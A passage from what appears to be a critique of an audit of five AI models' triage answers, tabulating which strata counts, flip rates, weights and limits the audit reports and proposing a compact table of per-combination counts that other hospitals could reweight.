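| The sampling frame and the number of cases excluded | Yes, with counts for obstetric visits and patients who left early |
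| The number of cases in each stratum | No |
| Flips in each direction in each stratum | Counts for a few categories, charts for others |
| Each stratum's share of the population | For urgency and complaint separately, not together |
| Weighted and unweighted averages, with intervals | Unweighted only |
| The flip rate on identical inputs | Direct test for one of five models |
| Prompts, settings and hosting service | Yes |
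| The limits of each result, beside the result | In the methods, an appendix and a chart caption, but not for the sampling in the abstract |
| The share of answers staff follow and the resulting harm | Not measured |

The missing counts would take little space. For the baseline prompt, the audit has five models and 40 combinations of urgency and complaint. A table with 480 numbers could give each combination's number of pairs, its share of hospital visits, and each model's flips in each direction. Another hospital could then replace the Boston shares with its own and calculate the gap for its own mix of urgency and complaints without testing new cases.
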